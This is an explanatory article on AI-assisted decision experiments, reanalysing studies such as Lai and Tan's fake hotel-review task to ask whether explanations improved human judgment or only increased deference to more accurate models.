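# Did early AI explanations improve human decisions, or only make people defer to more accurate models?

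## How assisted decisions are scored, and how deference alone can raise accuracy

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor might use a model's prediction of which patients are likely to return to hospital, or a judge might see an estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers call the pair a human-AI team, although only the person is accountable for the result. Many systems also explain why the AI made its recommendation, for instance by highlighting words in a text or giving a short written argument. The hope is that a doctor who can see the model's reasons will notice when they are bad and overrule it.

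From about 2018 to 2020, many experiments reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Critics replied that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about arithmetic, since very different changes in behaviour can produce the same rise in accuracy.

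### The standard experiment

In an assisted decision, as Fok and Weld (2022) describe it in *In Search of Verifiability*, the AI makes a recommendation and may explain it, and the person then decides using the case itself, the recommendation and any explanation. Researchers repeat this over a set of cases whose correct answers they know, and usually measure accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. In a pilot study reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. One group saw the model's recommendation with a confidence score, the AI's stated probability that its recommendation is right. Two other groups also saw the words that had influenced the model most.

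Experiments differ in when the recommendation appears. In the concurrent design, the person sees the case and the recommendation together. In the sequential design, the person answers first, then sees the recommendation and may change the answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that the sequential design lets researchers observe who changed their mind, but people may anchor on their first answer, and many workplaces do not collect one. The concurrent design avoids these problems, but researchers cannot observe what a given participant would have answered unaided, so they have to estimate unaided accuracy separately. Some newer studies split the process further. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals information in stages, which separates the effect of the AI's prediction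 from the added effect of the explanation.

### Four accuracy figures

A complete experiment measures the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, the team without an explanation, and the team with one. Published claims that explanations "help" are based on comparisons between different pairs of these measurements.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical experiment, people alone are right 60% of the time and the AI alone 85%. People who see the AI's recommendations are right 72% of the time, and those who also see explanations are right 76% of the time. Explained advice then improves on unaided judgment by 16 percentage points, but only 4 of those points came from the explanations, since the recommendations alone added 12. People with explained advice are also still 9 points less accurate than the AI alone. A paper could truthfully report any of these three results in its abstract.

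*Augmentation* means that the team is more accurate than the person alone. *Complementary performance* means that it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call the second condition synergy and write it as a pair of inequalities, one of which is augmentation. The invented team above achieves augmentation but not complementary performance. According to Fok and Weld, the same is true of a group of published studies, in which people given explanations were more accurate than unaided people and people given recommendations without explanations, but never more accurate than the AI alone.

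Complementary performance is a lax standard in one respect because it is purely relative, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) observe in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. A team that is right 58% of the time passes if its members manage 55% each, even if 58% is useless for the purpose. The standard also ignores how much time and effort the gain required. In another respect it is demanding, since augmentation that falls short of it can still matter where law or ethics requires a human decision. The AI alone is then not an available option, so the relevant measure is how much the person improves.

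### The agreement table

Accuracy alone does not show what people did with the advice. In a task with two options, every final decision falls into one of four cells. The names in the table come from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021).

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person agrees** | Correct decision (appropriate agreement) | Wrong decision (overtrust) |
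| **Person disagrees** | Wrong decision (undertrust) | Correct decision (appropriate disagreement) |

Let p be the accuracy of the AI, a the share of its right recommendations that the person goes along with, and b the share of its wrong recommendations that the person goes along with. The two cells with correct decisions add up to the team's accuracy:

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations (a high b), and underreliance means rejecting right ones (a low a). Appropriate reliance is ideally a = 1 and b = 0, which gives an accuracy of 1 whatever p is. The formula assumes there are only two options, because with four, for example, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still pick another wrong answer.

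Accuracy can vary widely at the same overall agreement rate, which is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten cases in which the AI is right seven times and the person agrees with it seven times. If the person accepts the seven right recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, the team's accuracy is 100%. If the person instead accepts all three wrong recommendations and rejects three right ones, the agreement rate is still 70%, but accuracy is 40%. Accepting one or two wrong recommendations at the same agreement rate gives an accuracy of 80% or 60%.

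The reverse also holds, and this matters more for judging explanations. In another of their hypothetical examples, the AI is again right 70% of the time, and people start out agreeing with half of its recommendations at random, for an accuracy of 50%. Two different explanations each raise accuracy to 60%. With the first, people agree less often, in 30% of cases, and only when the AI is right. With the second, people agree in 90% of cases, accepting every wrong recommendation and rejecting only correct ones. An experimenter who reported accuracy alone would rate the two explanations equally good.

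Researchers can recover all four cells from the published figures for the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the team's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for one condition of Liu and colleagues' experiment on predicting reoffending, where the AI was right about 67% of the time, participants agreed with it in about 86% of cases and the team was right about 62% of the time. These figures imply that participants accepted about 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

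By the same formula, an explanation that raises a by Δa and b by Δb changes accuracy by p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δb. If the AI is right 87% of the time, an explanation that raises both agreement rates by ten points adds 7.4 points to accuracy. People gain 8.7 points by accepting more right recommendations and lose 1.3 by accepting more wrong ones, because wrong recommendations are much rarer.

An agreement rate is also a poor measure of reliance because people often agree with an AI by coincidence. Two judges who are each right 84% of the time, and who err independently, will give the same answer to about 73% of two-option cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person sides with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's.

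### What deference does to accuracy

*Deference* means adopting the AI's answer more often without getting better at telling when it is right. In the extreme case, the person cannot tell at all, so a and b both equal the overall agreement rate, A. Schoeffer and colleagues show that expected accuracy is then (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A, which rises linearly with A if the AI is right more than half the time. At p = 0.7, agreeing in 70% of cases gives an expected accuracy of 0.58, and agreeing in all of them gives 0.70.

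This version leaves out whatever the person knows. A more realistic one starts with someone who would be right in a share h of cases without help. This person swaps their own answer for the AI's in a share d of cases, at random, which here means without regard to which answer is better. Accuracy is h in the cases where they keep their answer and p in the cases where they swap:

team accuracy = (1 − d)·h + d·p = h + d·(p − h)

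The gain is the rate of swapping multiplied by the accuracy gap. The content of an explanation is not part of this calculation. The table's three cases are illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results, although the starting figures in the first row are close to those in Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews.

| Person alone (h) | AI alone (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
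| 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

In the first row, someone who is barely better than chance gains 22 points by taking the AI's answer in six cases out of ten. In the agreement table, if the two make their errors independently, this person initially agrees with 51% of the right recommendations and 49% of the wrong ones. At d = 0.6 both figures are about 80%. The gap has shrunk from two points to less than one, so the person has become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad while becoming far more accurate. If a bare recommendation led people to take the AI's answer in 30% of cases and an explained one in 60%, the experiment would show an 11-point benefit from the explanation, all of it due to persuasion.

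*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, argues that users who follow every suggestion from a highly accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it.

In the second row, people still defer to the AI, but this no longer changes the score. At d = 0.5, again with independent errors, agreement with right recommendations rises from 84% to 92% and agreement with wrong ones from 16% to 58%, and the gains and losses cancel exactly. This is why some experiments use *matched accuracy*, in which the AI and the unaided participants are about equally accurate on the test items. Any rise in team accuracy must then come from something other than random swapping. In the third row, the AI is less accurate than the people, so the same persuasive explanation lowers the score.

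At d = 1, the team's answers are the AI's answers. Random swapping can therefore move a team's accuracy from the person's level to the AI's, but on average it can't raise it above the better of the two. In a small experiment, a team can exceed that limit by luck. In the ten-case example, where the AI is right seven times and the person agrees seven times, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person with no ability to tell right advice from wrong would beat the AI 18% of the time. With 100 cases, an AI accuracy of 60% and an agreement rate of 95%, the figure is about 31%.

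The formula h + d·(p − h) is best read as a baseline, because real people do not defer at random. They are more likely to defer when they feel unsure, and if their doubts are well founded, their accuracy will be higher than the formula predicts. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on the four-fifths of cases they find clear and 60% of the time on the rest, which averages to 0.84, and their AI partner is right 84% of the time on both kinds of case. If the person takes the AI's answer only when in doubt, the team reaches about 0.89, more than either achieves alone. The person saw no explanation and never assessed the AI's reasoning. They only needed to know when they were more likely to be wrong, an ability that Campagner and colleagues discuss as metacognitive sensitivity. So a team that outperforms both partners has done more than defer at random, but its success does not by itself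 show that explanations were the cause.

### The room for complementary performance

A team can outperform both the person and the AI by choosing well between their answers. At best, it would pick the correct answer whenever either gave it and fail only when both were wrong, so its maximum accuracy is 1 minus the chance that both are wrong. That chance depends on *error overlap*, the extent to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same items.

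Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, illustrate the idea with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and 5 of those cases are the same. Someone who chose the correct answer whenever either partner gave it would miss only those 5, which is 8 fewer than the AI, the more accurate partner. Hemmer and colleagues call these 8 cases the team's inherent potential. They call the 5 shared errors its collaborative potential, because correcting them would require an answer that neither partner gave alone.

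Two equally accurate partners can achieve complementary performance only if their errors differ. If each is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 2.6% of cases (0.16 × 0.16), and the perfect chooser scores about 0.97. If their errors coincide completely, the chooser scores 0.84, the same as either partner alone.

A wide accuracy gap tends to leave less room for a person and an AI together to beat the AI alone. If the person's accuracy is 0.51, the AI's is 0.87, and their errors are independent, the ceiling is about 0.94. That is 7 points above the AI, compared with 13 points in the matched case. Bansal and colleagues worried that a much weaker person might make every error the AI makes, and so catch none of them. They also conceded that a weak partner with independent errors can still be valuable, so a wide gap does not rule out complementary performance.

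In measured data, people and AI usually err on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Campagner and colleagues tabulated joint outcomes from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In the largest set of decisions, endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions. Their first answers were wrong 23% of the time and the AI's 27%. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 6% of decisions. In the published counts, both were wrong in 13%, which lowers the perfect chooser's score from 0.94 to 0.87. After seeing the AI's answers, the clinicians scored 0.80, slightly above their initial 0.77 and the AI's 0.73. Overlap exceeded the chance level in all seven studies, though only slightly in two. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that language models'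 errors were also positively correlated with people's on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. Prompting the model to look for factors others may have missed weakened the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

One reason for overlap is that the person and the AI draw on the same evidence, which can itself make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent confirmation when it partly repeats what they already know. They therefore count the shared evidence twice, and with enough overlap, even an informative recommendation can lead them to decide worse than they would without it.

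The perfect chooser only picks between the person's answer and the AI's, but people sometimes settle on an answer that neither gave. In a spinal X-ray study among the seven, the clinicians' first answer and the AI's were both wrong in 14 decisions, and the clinicians corrected 10 of them after a second look. In 16 of the 177 decisions where both were right, the clinicians switched to a wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues consider the case where people always keep an answer that the AI agrees with. They prove that complementary performance then requires the AI to be wrong more often than right when people reject its answer, and people's first answers to be wrong more often than right when they switch to the AI's.

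Random swapping cannot meet both conditions, because it puts the same mix of disagreements in each group. If the AI is right in most disagreements, it is also right in most of those where the person keeps their own answer, so the first condition fails. If the person is right in most disagreements, they are also right in most of those where they switch to the AI's answer, so the second fails.

Guo and colleagues use this to divide a team's shortfall into two parts. They measure the shortfall against a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and sides with whichever is more likely to be right. This is a lower benchmark than the perfect chooser. One part of the shortfall comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. An explanation that the AI derives from the case and its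 own recommendation gives the rational decision-maker no new information, so it cannot raise the benchmark. It can only help real people make better use of the information they already have.

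## The case that explanations improved people's decisions

Some decisions have to stay with people, however accurate a model becomes. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Judges could consult the scores if they knew the tool's limitations, but a score should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, cited this ruling as one reason to study assisted decisions. They also argued that a government should not have the authority to block information automatically, such as when a classifier labels it fake news. They therefore aimed to make human decision-makers more accurate.

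Lai and Tan also wanted people to keep their agency, meaning that they make the final decision and can ignore the model if they find it useless. They arranged forms of assistance on a spectrum from full human agency to full automation. Explanations without the model's answer are near the human end. Showing the answer moves the person towards automation, and adding a statement that the model is very accurate moves them further. Lai and Tan hoped that explanations could give people much of the same accuracy while influencing them less than such a statement does.

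The early position also drew on the idea that people could learn from a model. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) distinguished models that emulate people from models that discover patterns. An image classifier emulates people because human labels define the right answer. A model that predicts reoffending or spots fake reviews learns from what actually happened, so it can find patterns that people do not know. In their data on Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than specific places. Someone who understood the reason could use the pattern and notice where it fails, such as in a review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago.

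*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) points out that this argument assumes people miss information already in front of them. That assumption is plausible for fake hotel reviews, which people can barely tell from real ones.

### Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment

Lai and Tan used a public dataset of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, invented the other half. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the reviews to tell the real ones from the invented ones. This kind of classifier gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It classified 87% of the remaining 320 reviews correctly.

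Other crowdworkers then judged the same 320 reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews and earned a two-cent bonus for every correct answer. That makes 1,600 judgments per condition, which matches the figure in the reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). Researchers who share the concern about agency have continued to use the task. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) uses it to represent settings where an AI may do better on average but a person must still decide.

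Participants in the control condition saw only the review. Three groups saw an explanation without the model's answer:

- One group saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in a single colour.
- Another saw a heatmap, in which darker shades of blue marked heavier words.
- The last saw two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake.

Neither kind of highlighting showed whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review, because that could have revealed the answer. The other five groups saw the model's predicted label. One group saw it alone, and the other four saw it with either the two similar reviews, the heatmap, a heatmap of randomly chosen words, or a statement that the machine was about 87% accurate.

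Without the label, explanations helped only slightly. Unaided participants were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Both kinds of highlighting produced small but statistically significant improvements, while showing similar reviews did not. Lai and Tan suspected that even these gains depended on the practice reviews. One practice review was a fake that used the word "my" many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern later.

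The label made a much larger difference, and explanations added to it.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Gain over no help (points) | Gain over the label alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | – | – |
| Label | 61.9% | 10.8 | – |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| Label and accuracy statement | 74.6% | 23.5 | 12.7 |

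Adding the heatmap to the bare label raised people's accuracy about as much as the label alone had raised it over unaided judgment. People who saw the heatmap also came within about two points of those who were told how accurate the model was, without being told this themselves. Lai and Tan considered this the main argument for explanations, since a designer could get nearly the same accuracy while putting less pressure on people to comply. Even the best of these scores was well below the model's own 87%, and this gap later became the critics' main objection.

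### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

Lai and Tan also measured how often participants followed the predicted label, and called this trust. The rate was 78.7% with the heatmap, about the same as with the accuracy statement, and 73.4% with randomly highlighted words. Both rates were significantly higher than with the label alone. Lai and Tan concluded that even irrelevant details can make people trust a machine more. But they also argued that the 5.3-point gap between the real and random heatmaps showed more than a placebo effect, because people must have got something useful from the real one.

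The published figures give a minimum size for the placebo effect. If people shown only the predicted label followed right predictions at least as often as wrong ones, as Lai and Tan reported, their 61.9% accuracy means they agreed with the model at most about 66% of the time. Random highlighting raised agreement by at least 7 points, and highlighting the right words raised it by 5 more. Random highlighting therefore accounts for more than half of the heatmap's effect on agreement.

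The real heatmap could still be valuable if it helped people choose which predictions to follow. In all five conditions with a label, participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Lai and Tan took this as a sign that people can, to some extent, tell when a machine is right. However, the difference was statistically significant only with the accuracy statement and the random heatmap, not with the real heatmap or the similar reviews, the only genuine explanations among the five. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that people shown the real heatmap followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. The model was wrong in only about 200 of the 1,600 judgments per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

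Guo and colleagues reanalysed these data in their 2024 paper on measuring reliance. By their measure, people who saw the heatmap and people who saw the accuracy statement lost about the same amount of accuracy from relying on the model too much or too little. But people who saw the accuracy statement were better at choosing when to rely on the model. This is surprising because the statement was the same for every review, so it could not identify individual mistakes. Perhaps people who knew the model was strong kept their own answer only when they felt sure of it.

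Participants paid little attention to the accuracy figure itself. In a follow-up, Lai and Tan told some groups that the same model was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even a claimed accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, made people follow the model more than no figure at all. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times. People followed the model more after seeing random highlights or a percentage that gave them no reason to trust it, and Lai and Tan themselves urged caution for this reason.

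Whether the heatmap preserved agency depends on how one measures agency. Lai and Tan judged it by how much pressure the interface puts on people to follow the model, and highlighting a few words in blue applies less pressure than claiming 87% accuracy. Another measure is how often people decide against the model. Participants did so in about one case in five whether they saw the heatmap or the accuracy statement, so by this measure the heatmap preserved no more agency.

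### Other early successes

Bansal and colleagues later listed several more studies in which people given AI advice with explanations outperformed people working unaided. Few of those gains can be credited to the explanations alone, because some researchers never tested the advice without an explanation.

In a 2020 paper, Lai and colleagues used the hotel reviews again to test whether teaching people the model's patterns beforehand would help. They ran three experiments, each with 480 crowdworkers in six groups of 80. In the first, participants studied guidelines or worked examples, then judged reviews without further help. Their accuracy was about 60%, compared with 54.6% for unaided people in Bansal and colleagues' table. The improvement was significant for only two of the five tutorials.

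In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial and most also saw assistance with each review. Highlights in a single colour did not help significantly. Highlighting words typical of genuine reviews in green and words typical of fake ones in red raised accuracy to about 70%, roughly ten points above the tutorial alone. Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and an accuracy statement to the red and green highlights did not raise accuracy significantly further. Lai and colleagues welcomed this result because it meant people could do just as well without seeing the model's answer.

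No group saw the label without highlights, so the experiment did not measure how much the highlights improved decisions beyond the label alone. The colours also gave a strong hint about the label. A linear classifier's prediction depends on the sum of its word weights, so if a review has much more dark red than dark green, the model probably labels it fake.

Of the 320 participants who saw coloured highlights, 26 (8.1%) beat the model on the 20 reviews they were each given, and Lai and colleagues saw hope for human-AI synergy in this. Luck could account for the result. If every participant were right 72% of the time and made errors independently of the model, about 9% would outscore it on 20 reviews.

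Their third experiment offers better support for the early position. It compared highlights from the linear classifier, which was right 86.3% of the time, with highlights from BERT, a neural language model that was right 90.9% of the time. Participants saw no predicted labels. They were significantly more accurate with the linear classifier's highlights, even though it was the weaker model, so the content of an explanation mattered. The reason for the difference is less clear. The linear classifier's highlights may have taught people more about fake reviews, or may just have made the model's answer easier to guess.

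Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, tested doctors instead of crowdworkers. Their system, Prescience, learned from the records of about 50,000 operations to predict hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen. It showed a patient's risk and the factors that raised or lowered it, such as a high body mass index or a low volume of air per breath. Five anesthesiologists viewed replayed records and estimated the risk, with help from Prescience in about half the cases.

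The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. With Prescience, the doctors' score rose from 0.60 to 0.76 for predictions before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 for predictions during it. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that if anesthesiologists currently anticipate 15% of hypoxemic events, the system might let them anticipate 30%.

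These gains are relative to doctors' performance without help. The doctors always saw the risk score and its explanation together, so we can't tell from this experiment what the explanation added. Prescience alone scored 0.83 and 0.81, and Lundberg and colleagues noted that when doctors moved away from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

The explanations may have been useful in a way the experiment did not measure. An explanation that attributes a warning to a drop in breath volume shows an anesthesiologist what to correct, which a risk score alone does not. Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. Nearly nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reported in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that no prospective trial had directly compared AI with explanations against AI alone on patient outcomes around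 surgery.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured the gain from an AI's recommendations separately from the gain from its explanations. They showed crowdworkers photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 18 of the 24. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% when they saw only the AI's recommendation, and 74% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations therefore added 6 percentage points to the 22 gained from recommendations alone.

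The 6-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, compared with 65 who saw both. The test also treated their 2,016 answers as separate observations, although each person gave 24. Buçinca and colleagues did get the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

Their most encouraging result concerns the AI's mistakes. For half of the plates, each participant in the explained condition saw a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. For the other half, they saw four photographs of plates that it considered similar. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could see the error.

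When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient lists, a significant difference. When it was right, they did about equally well, at 78% with the photographs and 81% with the lists. People shown the photographs therefore accepted 78% of right recommendations and only 37% of wrong ones, a far wider gap than with the hotel-review heatmap. Buçinca and colleagues compared these rates only between the two kinds of explanation, so the photographs may have helped people catch errors they would have missed with a bare recommendation, or the ingredient lists may have made them less watchful. Most participants preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more.

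## The case that the gains came from deferring to a stronger model

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) disputed what Lai and Tan's 2019 hotel-review experiment had shown. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, they pointed out that the classifier was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people more willing to accept the AI's answer will raise their scores, even if it does not help them judge whether the answer is right.

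Lai and Tan had stressed that people followed right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues, reading the same agreement data, stressed that each added feature had made people more willing to follow both. They concluded that none of the features helped people calibrate their trust, that is, trust the AI more when it is likely to be right and less when it is not.

The published averages support this reading for the heatmap. They imply that people accepted about 74% of wrong predictions when they saw the heatmap, compared with at most about 66% when they saw the label alone.

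Zhang and colleagues thought the earlier design, with its wide accuracy gap between the AI and people, was suitable for studying how to increase trust. But when the gap is wide, people can do well by relying on the AI by default, so the design is a poor test of whether they rely on it at the right moments. For their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose a task on which the AI was only about ten points more accurate than the participants.

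### Bansal and colleagues' table

Bansal and colleagues, in a paper circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, extended the objection to eight studies of AI explanations. They reported that in each study the AI alone made more accurate decisions than people working with it. The only possible exception they knew of was Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 study of book recommendations, which did not compare explanations with simple alternatives such as showing the book's title.

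Three of the eight studies appear here for the first time. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked crowdworkers to estimate how likely borrowers were to default on loans. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave trivia experts and novices a computer teammate in the question-answering game Quizbowl.

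The table below reproduces the seven rows of Bansal and colleagues' table that have figures. An added last column gives the original papers' findings on the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's advice.

| Study | Task and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | Fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | +10.6 points with the heatmap |
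| Lai and colleagues | Fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Income above $50,000, accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% | No gain |
| Green and Chen | Loan default, rescaled score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | Best condition had no explanation |
| Lundberg and colleagues | Low blood oxygen, AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Fat content of food, accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% | +6 points |
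| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Apartment prices, average error (lower is better) | $331k | $200k | $232k | No gain |

Bansal and colleagues concluded from these studies that explanations had improved the teams' accuracy, but that the teams had still been less accurate than the AI. Every row with figures shows the teams falling short of the AI. Only two of those rows show that explanations improved accuracy, because most of the team scores provide little or no evidence about the effect of explanations.

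### Checking the rows against the original papers

The 74.6% in the first row comes from people who saw the predicted label and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate, but no explanation. The best score with an explanation was 72.5%, from the heatmap group. Using the highest-scoring team is a fair way to show that the AI beat every team, since that team was the most likely to show complementary performance. But the row measures the effect of telling people how accurate the model is.

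The second row combines figures from different experiments. The 54.6% figure is for untrained people, but everyone who saw the AI's label in Lai and colleagues' study had already taken a tutorial. The best-scoring group also had coloured highlights, written guidelines and an accuracy statement, so the 19-point rise could have come from any of these. The blood-oxygen row has the same weakness, because the anesthesiologists always saw the risk score and its explanation together.

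The income study counts against the idea that explanations helped at all. Zhang and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from them, and the trend was slightly downwards, but only nine people saw explanations. The 65% unaided accuracy in the row comes from a separate experiment on confidence scores. Unaided accuracy in the explanation experiment was 63%.

The loan row looks like the widest gap in the table, but the 0 and the 1 are there by definition. Green and Chen scored each probability estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, which rewards estimates close to what actually happened. They then rescaled the average score for each form of assistance:

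gain = (score with assistance − score without) / (model's score − score without)

This scale sets unaided people at 0 and the model at 1, however close their original scores were. In a parallel task on defendants awaiting trial, the average participant scored 0.768 before rescaling and the model scored 0.803, so the whole range from 0 to 1 may represent a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

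Bansal and colleagues' table does not identify the condition behind the 0.682. Green and Chen did test explanations, which listed the factors that raised or lowered the predicted risk. But their best results in both tasks came from a condition without explanations, in which people made an estimate, saw the model's prediction and then estimated again. If Bansal and colleagues used the best team result here too, this row also measures the effect of something other than explanations.

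The apartment study is the largest clean test in the table. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people and gave about four-fifths of them a model's price predictions. Some of them also saw how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and all the versions predicted the same prices for ordinary apartments. Having a model greatly reduced people's errors, but seeing how it worked did not reduce them further. Both here and in a replication with 750 people, those who saw all eight of the model's weights made the largest errors.

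The Quizbowl row has no figures, only the remark that the AI outperforms top trivia players. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that Feng and Boyd-Graber did not report the AI's accuracy on the questions in their study, so the row cannot show that the AI outperformed the team. Fok and Weld later classed Feng and Boyd-Graber's study as a success for explanations.

In the remaining study, on food, explanations did add 6 points. It is much less certain that the team did worse than the AI. Buçinca and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 75% in advance, but the team's 74% is an estimate from 65 people, and its margin of error is larger than the one-point difference.

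Only the hotel reviews and the food plates could support the claim that explanations helped by making people defer. In the other rows, the AI was more accurate than the people, and people given its advice usually had accuracy somewhere in between.

In two of those studies, explanations did not increase deference. Zhang and colleagues' participants switched to the AI's answer about as often with an explanation as without one. In the other study, people estimating the prices of ordinary apartments followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complex, hidden one. The critics were right that persuading people to follow the AI would have raised scores in these experiments, but explanations do not always have that effect.

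### Does deference account for the hotel-review scores?

We can use the deference formula, h + d·(p − h), to find the rate of random swapping, d, that would produce each of Lai and Tan's results. The person's accuracy, h, is 0.511, and the AI's accuracy, p, is 0.87.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Implied swapping rate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 61.9% | 0.30 |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 0.52 |
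| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 0.60 |
| Label and accuracy statement | 74.6% | 0.65 |

If the heatmap doubled the rate at which people swapped their own answers for the model's, from about 0.3 to 0.6, that would explain the whole 10.6-point gain even if nobody learned anything about fake reviews. But the formula would have fitted almost any result. Each row has one measured score and one adjustable number, so any score between 51.1% and 87% corresponds to some swapping rate between 0 and 1. The match therefore shows only that deference could have produced these results.

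The agreement rate is a better test because the formula was not fitted to it. If people's unaided errors were independent of the model's, people would agree with the model by coincidence about 51% of the time. Replacing their answers with the model's in 60% of cases would raise agreement to about 80%. The observed rate with the heatmap was 78.7%.

A rival explanation is that the heatmap improved people's own judgment, and they swapped in the model's answer no more often than with the bare label. This fits the results less well. To reach 72.5% this way, their own accuracy would have to rise from 51% to about 66%, which is hard to believe because the heatmap without a label improved accuracy only slightly. If errors are again assumed to be independent, people would also agree with the model only about 73% of the time, well below the observed rate. The explanation could still hold if people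 who learned from the highlights also picked up the model's mistakes, since they would then agree with it more often.

A mixture of learning and deference is harder to rule out. If the heatmap raised people's own accuracy to 57%, they would need to replace their answer with the model's in only about 52% of cases to score 72.5%. Some of the gain would then come from learning and the rest from deference, but the averages alone are not enough to determine how much came from each.

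People also accepted right predictions about 5 points more often than wrong ones. Random swapping with independent errors would produce a difference of less than 1 point. The larger difference could be a small sign that people had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, or it could be chance.

Even if the 5-point difference is real, deference could explain it. The reviews the model got wrong may have been easier than average for people. Random swapping would fit all the heatmap figures if unaided people were right on about 65% of those reviews and 49% of the others. Lai and Tan's control group judged the same 320 reviews without help, and the data are public, so researchers could check this.

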